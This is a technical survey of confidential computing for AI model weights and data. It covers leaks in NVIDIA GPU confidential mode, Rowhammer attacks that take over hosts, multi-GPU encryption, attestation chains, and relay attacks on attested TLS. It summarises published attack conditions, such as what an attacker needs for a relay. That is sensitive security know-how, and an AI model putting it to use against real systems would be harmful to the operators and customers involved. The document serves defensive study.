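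The researchers' preprint treated this as denial of service, which the threat model excludes, but their 2026 paper says it partly undermines the integrity of execution. The later view seems fairer, since a host that can interfere with the order of operations has more influence than one that can only stop them.

SEC2 cannot encrypt, so the signals it sends to report that it has finished wiping memory are unprotected, and the host could tamper with them. NVIDIA's newer drivers include a separate encryption key for wiping commands, but the researchers found that nothing used it yet.

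The researchers did not obtain any prompts or weights through these findings. Gu and colleagues concluded that confidential mode secures bulk data, but "not always the context around it". However, they could examine the CUDA path, which carries the prompts and weights, less than any other. Their results, though good evidence about the driver's other channels, are therefore much weaker evidence about the transfers that matter most to the hospital and the model owner.

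They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the queue information and hiding the timing differences. Their 2026 paper doesn't mention a reply from NVIDIA.

### Removing the staging buffer

Many of these leaks exist because the driver and the GPU have to communicate through memory that the host can read. NVIDIA's programmers must decide for each data structure whether to encrypt it, and much of the software predates confidential mode, so it is easy to miss one.

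A newer approach, trusted I/O, would let the GPU read and write a CVM's private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the traffic on the PCIe link. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. The processor's security software checks the GPU's identity and measurements, and the guest decides whether to accept the GPU. The server's IOMMU, the hardware that controls which memory each device can reach, then gives the accepted GPU access to the private memory and blocks others.

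NVIDIA planned trusted I/O for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. But Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver that both generations still used staging buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the kernel's first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, and the rest was to follow in later versions.

An H100 can currently reach only the pages that a CVM has marked as shared, which, as Nertney notes, also protects the CVM from a malicious GPU. With the direct access that trusted I/O provides, a flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose other secrets in the CVM's memory as well as the data already on the GPU.

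### Attacks on the GPU itself

Researchers have found other weaknesses in NVIDIA GPUs, including leaks through shared caches, poor isolation between GPU partitions, and ways to inject code into GPU programs. Gu and colleagues point out that such attacks typically assume the attacker can already use the same GPU as the victim. When one CVM has the whole GPU, an outsider would first have to break into that CVM, which would already give them control of the GPU because the CVM has full authority to configure it.

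Rowhammer is a more recent concern. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that accesses one row of cells fast enough can drain charge from the rows beside it until some bits flip. GPUHammer, the first such attack on a separate graphics card, appeared in 2025. It flipped bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, to make AI models less accurate. The same tests produced no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM.

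*GPUBreach* (2026) used bit flips on the A6000 to corrupt the GPU's page tables and so gain control of the system. The attack assumed the owner had switched off error correction. NVIDIA advised switching it on at the time.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then showed in *GPUThor* that error correction was not enough to protect GPU memory from bit flips. They flipped bits on four workstation GPUs, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. On the A6000, they produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The GPU stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error, so the GPU changes the wrong bit and carries on with corrupted data.

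With error correction on, four banks of the A6000's memory produced 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. The missed error let the researchers take full control of the host, even with the IOMMU active. The researchers could also exploit some of the detected errors, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before shutting down the affected programs. With those errors, they took over the host only when the IOMMU was off.

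The researchers tested whether GPUThor could take over the host with error correction on using only one of their four cards, the A6000. The other three were rented, and the cloud provider did not let the researchers enable error correction. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reported that the attack took over the host from all four cards with error correction on.

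None of these results involves a GPU in confidential mode. All four vulnerable cards belong to the Ampere generation, which predates that mode, and Lin and colleagues found no flips on the GPUs they tested with HBM, the type of memory in the H100. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because according to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's notice on Rowhammer suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected too. If someone managed to flip bits in their memory, the GPU's access rules would not detect the change. Lin and colleagues add that NVIDIA's newer server GPUs still use error correction of the same basic strength, so a triple flip could get past it.

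The attacker would also need to run a program on the GPU. If the hospital's CVM has the whole GPU, the attacker must first get a program into the CVM. The operator has more reason to worry, because it rents GPUs to strangers and the demonstrated attack gives the attacker control of the host. OSG (2026), a research computing network, reports that NVIDIA now advises combining error correction with IOMMU isolation and using data-centre GPUs where security matters most. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

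## Extending protection to multi-GPU servers, racks and training clusters

Large models often don't fit on one GPU. The biggest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 GB at two bytes each, while a standard H100 has 80 GB of memory. The inference program has to split such a model across several GPUs, which then exchange data throughout the computation.

In one common arrangement, each GPU holds a slice of every layer. The GPUs calculate their parts of a layer's output and combine them before the next layer can start. These intermediate results, called activations, can reveal the prompt's content. Training also produces gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change. Groups of GPUs work through different batches of training data and average their gradients to keep their copies of the model identical. Gradients can reveal training examples. An eavesdropper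 who had an early copy of the weights, knew the training settings and recorded every averaged gradient could calculate the later weights.

Inside a server, this traffic crosses NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and the NVSwitch chips that route it. Between servers, it crosses a network.

### Eight GPUs in one server

For Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitch chips in a server to a single CVM. The CPU and the GPUs still exchange encrypted data through staging buffers, but NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption to make the mode faster, so the GPUs send each other plaintext. NVIDIA also extended attestation to cover the switches.

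No other customer has a GPU on those links, so a rogue virtual machine can't intercept the traffic, but someone with physical access might. An answer in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could compromise the traffic but lists practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it is probably hard to get. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach the equipment, which could slow or corrupt transfers enough for the customer to notice. As with opening the GPU's package, these obstacles would hinder a lone technician more than a cloud company. According to the same answer, NVIDIA deliberately traded security for speed because customers wanted it.

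Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but customers had to wait for software support. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs in one CVM, but NVIDIA's (2025) release notes from that month still limited each CVM to one Blackwell GPU. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not show up in an eight-GPU CVM. A later post confirms that, with NVIDIA's 590 driver, eight-GPU B200 systems work with full NVLink encryption.

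NVIDIA has also tested the newer HGX B300 server. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that confidential mode reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5% for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. At one byte per weight, that model is too large for a single B300, so its activations must have crossed NVLink. The test measured inference speed, not training speed or security. Gu and colleagues' security study of the H100 used one GPU per CVM, so it provides no evidence about NVLink on either generation.

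### Racks of 72 GPUs

NVIDIA's largest systems use NVLink to connect a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in January 2026, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and NVIDIA describes them and their interconnects as one "unified security domain". VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. Each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second over NVLink, so only dedicated hardware could encrypt the traffic without slowing it badly.

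A larger domain lets a larger model run without its activations leaving protected hardware. But a single flaw can also affect more GPUs, because GPUs connected by NVLink can access each other's memory. The customer also depends more on NVIDIA, which supplies the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between them in this rack. In an HGX server, Intel or AMD supplies the CPU that isolates the CVM.

In *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, Roach (2026) reports seeing a Vera Rubin rack running OpenAI workloads in July. This is evidence that the rack works, but not that its confidential mode does. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" for the rack but gives no measurements to support it.

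In October 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and two eight-GPU Rubin servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The newer Vera Rubin rack was not on that list, nor is it in NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which lists the hardware NVIDIA has validated for Confidential Containers. The largest Blackwell configuration in *Supported Platforms* is a B200 server with several GPUs.

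| System | GPUs | Traffic between GPUs | State of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGX H100 and H200 | 8 | Plaintext | In general release |
| HGX B200 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Released, and a user reports that it works |
| HGX B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | NVIDIA has published an inference benchmark |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | NVIDIA announced support in October 2026 |
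| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | NVIDIA announced it in January 2026 |

The October announcement also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which doesn't use a CVM. An AI developer rents a dedicated server and runs its own software directly on the hardware, with attestation and encryption to keep the infrastructure company out. Sina reports that the product is meant for frontier developers who want to run models in other companies' data centres. Removing the operator's hypervisor eliminates one powerful means of attack. But the server is still in the operator's building, so the customer depends even more on protection against physical attacks.

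### The standards for admitting a device

NVLink encryption is NVIDIA's own technology. The industry has developed three standards that work together to protect the PCIe link between a CPU and its devices.

NVIDIA's driver agrees keys with the GPU using SPDM, a DMTF standard that also establishes a device's identity. The device presents certificates that lead back to its manufacturer, signs a fresh random number to prove it holds the matching private key, and reports its measurements. SPDM isn't specific to GPUs, and NVIDIA also uses it to attest network hardware.

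PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, publishes the other two. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts packets on the PCIe link in hardware, and detects packets that someone has altered or replayed. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a device joins a CVM:

1. The host assigns the device to the CVM, but the device cannot yet reach the CVM's private memory.
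2. The processor's security software authenticates the device through SPDM and sets up the IDE keys.
3. The device locks its configuration and reports it.
4. The guest checks the report and the measurements, then accepts or rejects the device.
5. An accepted device can start work. If the host later changes a locked setting, the device enters an error state and has to stop handling the guest's data.

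Intel and AMD implement the processor's side of this in different components. In Intel TDX Connect, the TDX Module manages the device's access to private memory. In AMD SEV-TIO, firmware on the AMD Secure Processor sets up the connection, and the processor checks the device's memory accesses against the Reverse Map Table.

Once the guest has accepted a GPU, the GPU can read a block of weights directly from the guest's private memory instead of through the staging buffer. The processor decrypts the data as it leaves memory, the IDE hardware encrypts it for the PCIe link, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster because it avoids the extra copy and the software encryption.

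The CPU and GPU must both support the standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass IDE traffic through. NVIDIA calls Blackwell the first GPU capable of this kind of access, but NVIDIA's 590 driver still used staging buffers.

### What a training run adds

A frontier training run uses far more GPUs than one rack holds, so gradients have to leave the NVLink domain. Each copy of a 70-billion-weight model produces about 140 GB of gradients per step, at two bytes per weight, and can't continue until it receives the average across all copies.

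Training clusters usually move this data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one server's network card reads from its GPU's memory and another server's card writes to its own GPU's memory, bypassing both CPUs. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed its version, GPUDirect RDMA, as incompatible with confidential mode. The GPU's firewall is meant to stop outside devices, including the network card, from reading plaintext in protected memory. The gradients instead have to pass through the staging buffer into the CVM, which encrypts them again for the network, and the receiving server reverses the process. TDISP could eventually let a CVM admit the network card as well, but the card's firmware would then be part of the TCB, and the cards would still have to encrypt the traffic between servers.

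Hopper's Protected PCIe mode supports only NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, and not the custom communication software that some developers write to get more speed out of a cluster. It also lacks several CUDA functions that let programs share GPU memory or send the same data to many GPUs at once. These restrictions come from the same 2025 release notes, which predate multi-GPU support for Blackwell, so NVIDIA may have lifted some since.

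Unlike Hopper's single-GPU mode, Protected PCIe also can't replace an encryption key during a run. If a long run uses up the key's initialisation vectors, the application crashes, and the CVM must be restarted to get new keys. The release notes also warn that an attacker who controls the machine could collect a large amount of ciphertext under one key and try to break the encryption.

Restarting a training run requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state. In a common setup, this takes at least 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB for a 70-billion-weight model. The CVM has to encrypt the checkpoint before writing it to the operator's storage. The GPU's session keys don't survive a reset, so the developer needs a separate key that outlasts the machine and that only an attested replacement can obtain. Encryption alone wouldn't stop the host from supplying an older checkpoint,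 so the developer also has to keep a trusted record of the latest one.

Machines in a large cluster fail often enough that the steps for replacing one matter. A replacement Hopper server has to start a CVM, attest eight GPUs and four switches, obtain the key and load its part of the checkpoint before the run can continue. Faulty firmware can cause more failures. One version for Hopper servers made a GPU or switch more likely to disappear from the PCIe bus when the server was power-cycled. NVIDIA fixed the problem in the next release.

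When a run slows down or produces strange results, engineers normally profile the GPUs, but confidential mode disables the performance counters. NVIDIA's Nsight profiling tools also do not work in Protected PCIe mode. Developer mode keeps the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. If a run's keys depend on attestation, engineers therefore have to reproduce the problem elsewhere with data that isn't secret. Some missing tools have substitutes. For example, the 2025 release did not support CUDA's usual GPU timing functions, which some programs use to choose the fastest version of a calculation, but NVIDIA reports that the inference library FlashInfer now reads a timer on the GPU instead.

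The number of devices in a large cluster makes it harder to protect. *Google NVIDIA Extend AI Partnership With Massive Infrastructure Expansion* reports that Google can connect 80,000 GPUs at a single site, using instances that NVIDIA says are built on the Vera Rubin NVL72. That would take more than 1,100 racks with about 40,000 CPUs. A verifier would have to check about 120,000 processors, plus switches and network cards, and would need an expected firmware version for each type of device. Each server that receives a decryption key also gives an attacker another place to steal the weights, or at least the part that server holds.

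### TPUs, Trainium and AMD Instinct

Several frontier developers also use chips from companies other than NVIDIA. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom. A copy of the weights on an unprotected chip is just as useful to a thief, even if the developer protects its other chips well.

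Jang's survey of public documents found native confidential computing only on NVIDIA's accelerators. Google's seventh-generation TPU has a root of trust, secure boot and protected debugging. But at an October 2025 workshop, a Google representative said that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and that Google might plan to add it if demand grew. Jang reports that NVIDIA began its own research because one customer asked. Google DeepMind had already listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" as part of its highest security level in May 2024. Google Cloud offers CVMs on CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, but neither protects a model once it is on a TPU.

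Amazon's Trainium chips rely on the Nitro System, which isolates customers from each other and can attest the software before weights are decrypted. A developer who trains on Trainium therefore has some assurance about what software is running but still has to trust Amazon. The same is true of Nitro Enclaves, which have historically covered only the CPU.

The lack of memory encryption in TPUs and Trainium, which Jang counts against them, is a weak basis for comparison because the H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory either. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, whose memory sits outside the GPU package, does. The more important difference is that NVIDIA's confidential mode shuts out the host. Jang's evidence suggests that TPUs and Trainium had no equivalent at the end of 2025, though Google and Amazon may have added features since.

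Jang says AMD Instinct GPUs can join a CVM through SEV-TIO, but considers this weaker than NVIDIA's approach because the GPU has no enclave of its own and depends on the CPU and the PCIe link. That judgment may be a little harsh, because NVIDIA's GPUs also depend on a CVM and TDISP requires a device to protect the data it receives. But SEV-TIO covers only the PCIe connection, so a training run would also need protection for the links between GPUs. VentureBeat presents AMD's Helios rack as an open-standards alternative to Vera Rubin, but does not describe equivalent rack-wide encryption.

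## Remote attestation of processors and GPUs

Customers who rent a remote server can't see which chips are in it or what they are running. They have to rely on attestation reports, which help only if somebody checks them properly and the data then goes to the machine that produced them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has a general architecture for this called Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS).

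In RATS, the attester produces evidence about itself, here an attestation report. The verifier evaluates the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. In the hospital example, the CVM is the attester and the hospital is the relying party. The verifier can be a program on the hospital's own computer or a service that someone else runs.

*TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes the two arrangements that RATS allows. In the background-check model, the hospital receives the report and passes it to the verifier. In the passport model, the CVM sends its report to the verifier and then gives the hospital the verifier's signed result. In *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, Mihalcea (2026) considers background checks essential where the evidence must be as fresh as possible. Passports scale better and still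 work when the hospital can't reach the verifier.

### One attestation from start to finish

Miladinovic and his co-authors develop Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation in CVMs, and have published its procedure in detail. With an AMD processor, the hospital's check would go like this:

1. The hospital's software generates a nonce, 64 random bytes that it uses only once, and sends it to the CVM.
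2. Software in the CVM creates a new key pair for this connection. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and gives the result to the chip.
3. The chip copies the hash into a report with the launch measurement, the firmware versions and the guest's security settings, then signs the report.
4. The verifier traces the signature from the chip's certificate, through an intermediate one, to AMD's root certificate. It should also check whether AMD has revoked any of them.
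5. The verifier recalculates the hash and compares the other fields with the hospital's policy, which lists acceptable measurements and the oldest acceptable firmware.
6. If everything matches, the hospital sends the records.

The hash in step 2 is:

report data = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce)

The nonce prevents replay, because an earlier report contains a hash of a different nonce. The public key links the report to the connection that will carry the records.

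Step 5 needs reference values, which are the hashes the verifier expects. The chip vendor can supply them for its firmware, but the hospital also needs them for the guest's kernel and the inference program. The IETF is drafting the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, a common format for publishing these values. The draft's summary in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* states that it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence itself.

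Chip vendors also use different report formats. The IETF's Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a common alternative. It is a signed list of claims, such as the nonce, the hardware model and whether debugging is on, written in JSON or a more compact binary encoding. A verifier service can return its result as an EAT, so the hospital's software doesn't have to parse AMD's and Intel's formats. The standard defines how to write the claims, but the hospital still has to decide which values to accept.

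### Checking the GPU

The GPU needs its own attestation. Gu and colleagues traced the procedure on an H100. NVIDIA's verifier runs inside the CVM and first collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver. It replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false certificate chain. It then checks with an online NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

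The GPU signs its report with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. The report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks their signatures and compares them with the measurements in the report. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start sending it work.

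### Tying the GPU to the right machine

The hospital now has genuine reports from a CVM and a GPU, but they could come from different machines. Suppose the operator connects the CVM to a device that the operator can read, and keeps a healthy H100 in another server. When the CVM asks for a GPU report, the operator forwards the request to the H100 and returns its answer. Both signatures are valid and both reports are fresh, but the weights go to the device the operator can read. Using the same nonce for both reports doesn't help, because the operator can forward the nonce too.

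Composite attestation has to link the processor's report to the GPU's. The SPDM exchange between the driver and the GPU provides part of this link. The GPU signs the exchange with a certified key, so the driver knows which GPU is at the other end of the encrypted session. The verifier must then confirm that the GPU report came from that device. The processor's report completes the link by identifying the software in the CVM, including the driver and the verifier.

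Checking the GPU's report inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) fails if the processor's measurement leaves out the verifier, because the host could then supply an altered version that approves any GPU. The CVM can also put a hash of the GPU's report in its own report data, so a remote verifier can check the two together. An Entity Attestation Token (EAT) can contain other tokens, but nesting two reports doesn't prove they came from the same machine. An eight-GPU Hopper server needs at least 13 linked reports: one for the CVM, eight for the GPUs and four for the NVSwitch chips.

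CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* used Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services to examine whether attestation worked consistently across Intel TDX and H100 GPUs on early-access Google Cloud machines. A customer who gets separate results from two services still has to establish that both results describe the same machine.

### Who should run the verifier

| Verifier | Who runs it | What the hospital has to trust |
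|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own program | The hospital | The chip vendors' certificates and reference values |
| NVIDIA's local verifier | Software in the CVM | That software and NVIDIA's online services |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | Intel's service and its signing key |
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's service and its signing key |
| A cloud company's service | The operator | The operator |

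NVIDIA's local verifier still depends on NVIDIA's online services for revocation checks and reference values. The host carries this traffic and can block it, so the verifier should treat a missing response as a failure. Otherwise, the host could hide a revocation by cutting the connection.

The hospital already has to trust Intel's and NVIDIA's chips, so the companies' attestation services add less risk than they might seem to. But the services give an attacker another signing key to steal. Mihalcea adds that an outside verifier can learn which machines a customer is using and when.

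If the operator runs the verifier, the hospital loses its independent check. A dishonest operator could issue a favourable result for an ordinary server, and the hospital couldn't tell unless it also obtained the original report and checked it elsewhere. An operator-run service can still catch configuration mistakes, or a rogue technician who has no access to the service.

A virtual TPM, which records how the guest's software starts, can bring the same problem back. Muhammad Usama Sardar (2025) of TU Dresden asked who owns the secret behind the virtual TPM's main key on Microsoft Azure and who signs that key. If the operator does both, the virtual TPM's measurements depend partly on the operator's honesty, even if someone else verifies the processor's report.

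### Attested TLS

Once an attestation report has passed verification, the hospital must make sure its records go to the machine that produced the report. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts the connection and authenticates the server's name, but it doesn't show what software the server is running. If attestation is separate from the TLS connection, one machine can answer the challenge while another receives the data.

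Attested TLS ties the attestation report to the TLS connection. When a TLS 1.3 connection opens, the client and the server each contribute a fresh value to a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the server signs the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate. Cocos AI puts the attestation report inside that certificate. The client checks that the report contains the hash of the certificate's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can complete the connection. If that key has never left the confidential virtual machine (CVM), the client must be talking to the CVM.

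In intra-handshake attestation, the report arrives while the two sides are still setting up the connection. Post-handshake attestation sets up the encrypted connection first, then sends the report through it. A third option is to use a report from before the handshake, but Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) found in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* that this option allows replay.

### Seven bindings that did not stop a relay

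In a relay attack, the client accepts a genuine report from one machine and then encrypts its data to another. Sardar's team searched for such attacks with ProVerif, a tool that explores what an attacker in control of the network could do to a protocol. They tested this property:

client accepted (report, x) and server produced (report, y) ⇒ x = y

Here *x* and *y* are the secrets that the client and the genuine server hold for their connections. If the same report can appear with two different secrets, a third party may be between the client and the server.

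The researchers distinguished three levels of binding. The weakest ties the report to the Diffie-Hellman secret, the next ties it to a key that protects the rest of the handshake, and the strongest ties it to the key that encrypts the client's data. They tested seven values that a system could put in the report data.

| Contents of the report data | Systems that used it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's original design |
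| Separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft |

The early exporter is a value that TLS derives from the client's opening message, before the server contributes anything. None of the seven methods prevented a relay. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the affected Meta system as Private Processing for WhatsApp. Contrast, made by Edgeless Systems, runs containers in confidential virtual machines (CVMs).

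The security firm Trail of Bits had already reviewed Meta's system without finding the attack. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the review did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker's task depends on what the report contains. If it contains only the client's nonce, the attacker can pass the nonce to a genuine CVM, collect a valid report and give it to the client. The client then encrypts its data to the attacker. This requires:

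- the ability to intercept or redirect the client's connection
- access to a genuine CVM whose report the client would accept
- a way past any other identity check, such as the private key for the service's ordinary certificate

If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. With that key, the attacker can sign its own Diffie-Hellman exchange and show the client the genuine report, without having to break the encryption.

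Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, so an attacker would normally have to extract it while the client was still connecting. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* says extracting the key requires physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Sardar's team lists conditions that make extraction easier, including a bug in the guest's code and a key provisioned from outside the confidential VM.

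Poor randomness could also make the key predictable. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flaw that let AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. The chip signs whatever the guest puts in the report data, so a valid signature doesn't show that the key is hard to guess or that only the guest has it. The draft doesn't claim that the Zen 5 flaw broke any attested TLS system.

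The leaked key became the main point of dispute. According to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, Mihalcea of Arm asked why the analysis considered only a leak of this particular key, and Sardar replied that this was where the attack lay. *TEE Anchor*, a proposal from September 2026, treats binding the report to the server's certificate as robust and binding it to a nonce alone as weak, while Sardar's team counts both as broken. The proposal is right that binding to a nonce alone is much easier to exploit than binding to the certificate. But a customer who buys attestation as a second line of defence loses that defence with either binding once the key has leaked.

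*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied NVIDIA's GPUs) analyses relays in a similar way. The researchers found that when one long-lived key both identifies the service and links it to the attestation report, an attacker who steals that key can run a substitute service on ordinary hardware. Their system, TLSLatch, instead attests the server's Diffie-Hellman value for the current connection and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. A stolen certificate key alone is then not enough, but by their analysis, an attacker could still succeed if they have the service's credentials and can read data in a genuine TEE that the client accepts.

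### How vendors and the IETF responded

The researchers first contacted a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI's developers publicly acknowledged the attack in February 2026. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. VulDB's *CVE-2026-33697 in cocos* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel processors. As of 27 March, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) recorded no known exploitation.

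Cocos AI's developers conceded that their protocol's security depended entirely on keeping the key inside the TEE. They argued that the protocol still proved the platform's integrity, and that an attacker would have to both break the TEE's isolation and intercept the connection. They planned to adopt a stronger binding from Sardar's team and then explore post-handshake attestation.

Other developers acted over the summer. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype in July, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory the same month. The vendor Privasys moved two of its software libraries to post-handshake attestation in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues still listed both Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. Meta's updated design includes the server's public key, which should stop an attacker from forwarding a nonce but doesn't help if the private key leaks.

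Cocos AI also had a bug on AMD processors that let its software accept an attestation report with empty report data. The check meant to bind the report to the connection could therefore pass even when the two were not bound. The bug has a severity score of 9.1 in the August advisory.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw is in one way of binding a report to a connection and does not affect the hardware root of trust. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the distinction is sound. Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because its severity score of 7.5 is higher than those of several attacks on the chips. That comparison is weak because some physical attacks have no score, as vendors exclude them from their threat models, and a relay attack against a key-bound design may need one of those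 physical attacks to obtain the key.

The IETF's SEAT group is developing a standard for attested TLS. Its charter, in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, commits the group to working with researchers on formal analysis and forbids changes to existing TLS messages or to the way TLS derives its keys. This is a problem for the repair that Cocos AI plans to adopt, which modifies the message containing the server's signature. Even that repair would reach only the middle level of binding.

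Sardar favours the post-handshake route and is the lead author of a proposal for it, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026). An exported authenticator is a proof of identity that one side sends after the connection opens. At an earlier meeting, reported in the IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from sending data before the attestation result arrives. In March, Jonathan Hoyland warned that successive exported authenticators are not bound to each other, so a second report an hour later might come from a different device.

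The group decided to agree on use cases before choosing a protocol. Its use-cases document, which Mihalcea edits, calls binding to the connection "paramount" and cites the CVE. In late September 2026, this was still the only draft the IETF listed as adopted by the group. The intra-handshake and post-handshake proposals remained individual submissions.

### What a valid report does not show

Even with a perfect binding, the hospital would learn only which code started on which kind of chip, not whether the code is malicious. Someone the hospital trusts would still have to review the source, build it and confirm that the result has the expected hash. Public logs of approved software, such as Apple's, make it harder to give one customer a special version, but outsiders still have to inspect what the logs contain.

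Code that passes attestation can still have bugs. GitLab's *GHSA-rh99-wc69-c255* (2026) describes a flaw in Contrast's file-copying rules that let a malicious process on the host overwrite files inside a CVM and take it over. The flawed version's measurement would have matched its reference value until someone removed that value from the list. Repeating the attestation shortens how long a change can go unnoticed, but Mihalcea knows of no current system that guarantees a machine will stay within policy between checks.

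A report doesn't show where the machine is either. The same chip and software produce an equally valid report in a guarded data centre and in an attacker's workshop, where the attacker can try physical attacks undisturbed. An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key with an interposer can sign reports for code that isn't running. In a diversion attack, the client reaches the wrong machine, which can present its own genuine report. SC Media's account conflates diversion with relaying, but binding a report to the connection doesn't stop diversion.

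AMD's reports include a chip identifier, so the hospital could accept only certain chips. But it would need a trustworthy list of them, and Sardar and colleagues note that how to get one remains an open question. *TEE Anchor* proposes proving which organisation a machine belongs to. That would rule out a machine in a stranger's workshop, but the data-centre company's machines would still pass, which doesn't help if the hospital suspects that company.

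## Memory encryption and attacks on the memory bus

A customer can trust an attestation report only while its signing key stays secret. On Intel servers, that key passes through main memory, and anyone who can open the server can attach a device at the memory module sockets on the motherboard. How much the device can read or change depends on how the processor encrypts memory.

### The encryption engine

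The memory controller, the part of the processor that exchanges data with the memory modules, contains an encryption engine. The engine uses AES, a standard cipher that handles 16 bytes at a time. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025), in *Heracles*, describe AMD's version, a mode called XEX:

C = AES_K(P ⊕ T_A) ⊕ T_A

P is a 16-byte plaintext block, C is the ciphertext and K is the guest's key. The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which combines two values bit by bit. T_A is the tweak, a number the engine derives from the physical address A. Intel uses XTS mode, which builds on the same construction.

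Suppose the hospital's program writes "result: positive", which is exactly 16 bytes, at address A for one patient. An hour later it reuses the address for another patient with the same result:

first write: C₁ = AES_K("result: positive" ⊕ T_A) ⊕ T_A

second write: C₂ = AES_K("result: positive" ⊕ T_A) ⊕ T_A

The right-hand side is unchanged, so C₁ = C₂. An observer who knows the first patient's result can therefore learn the second patient's without the key. At another address, the tweak would differ, and so would the ciphertext. Deterministic encryption like this is fast and needs no extra storage because the engine can process each block on its own.

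### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Confidentiality keeps outsiders from reading data, and integrity lets the processor detect data that somebody has altered. Integrity is usually provided by a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Freshness means that a read returns the data most recently written. A MAC alone can't guarantee this, because an attacker can save a block with its tag and later restore both, and the old tag will still match the old block.

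To detect old data, the processor has to keep some record of the latest write where an attacker can't roll it back. The encrypted link to a GPU needs only one message counter at each end, because messages arrive in order. But a program can read memory in any order, so each small block needs its own counter, and the counters don't all fit on the chip.

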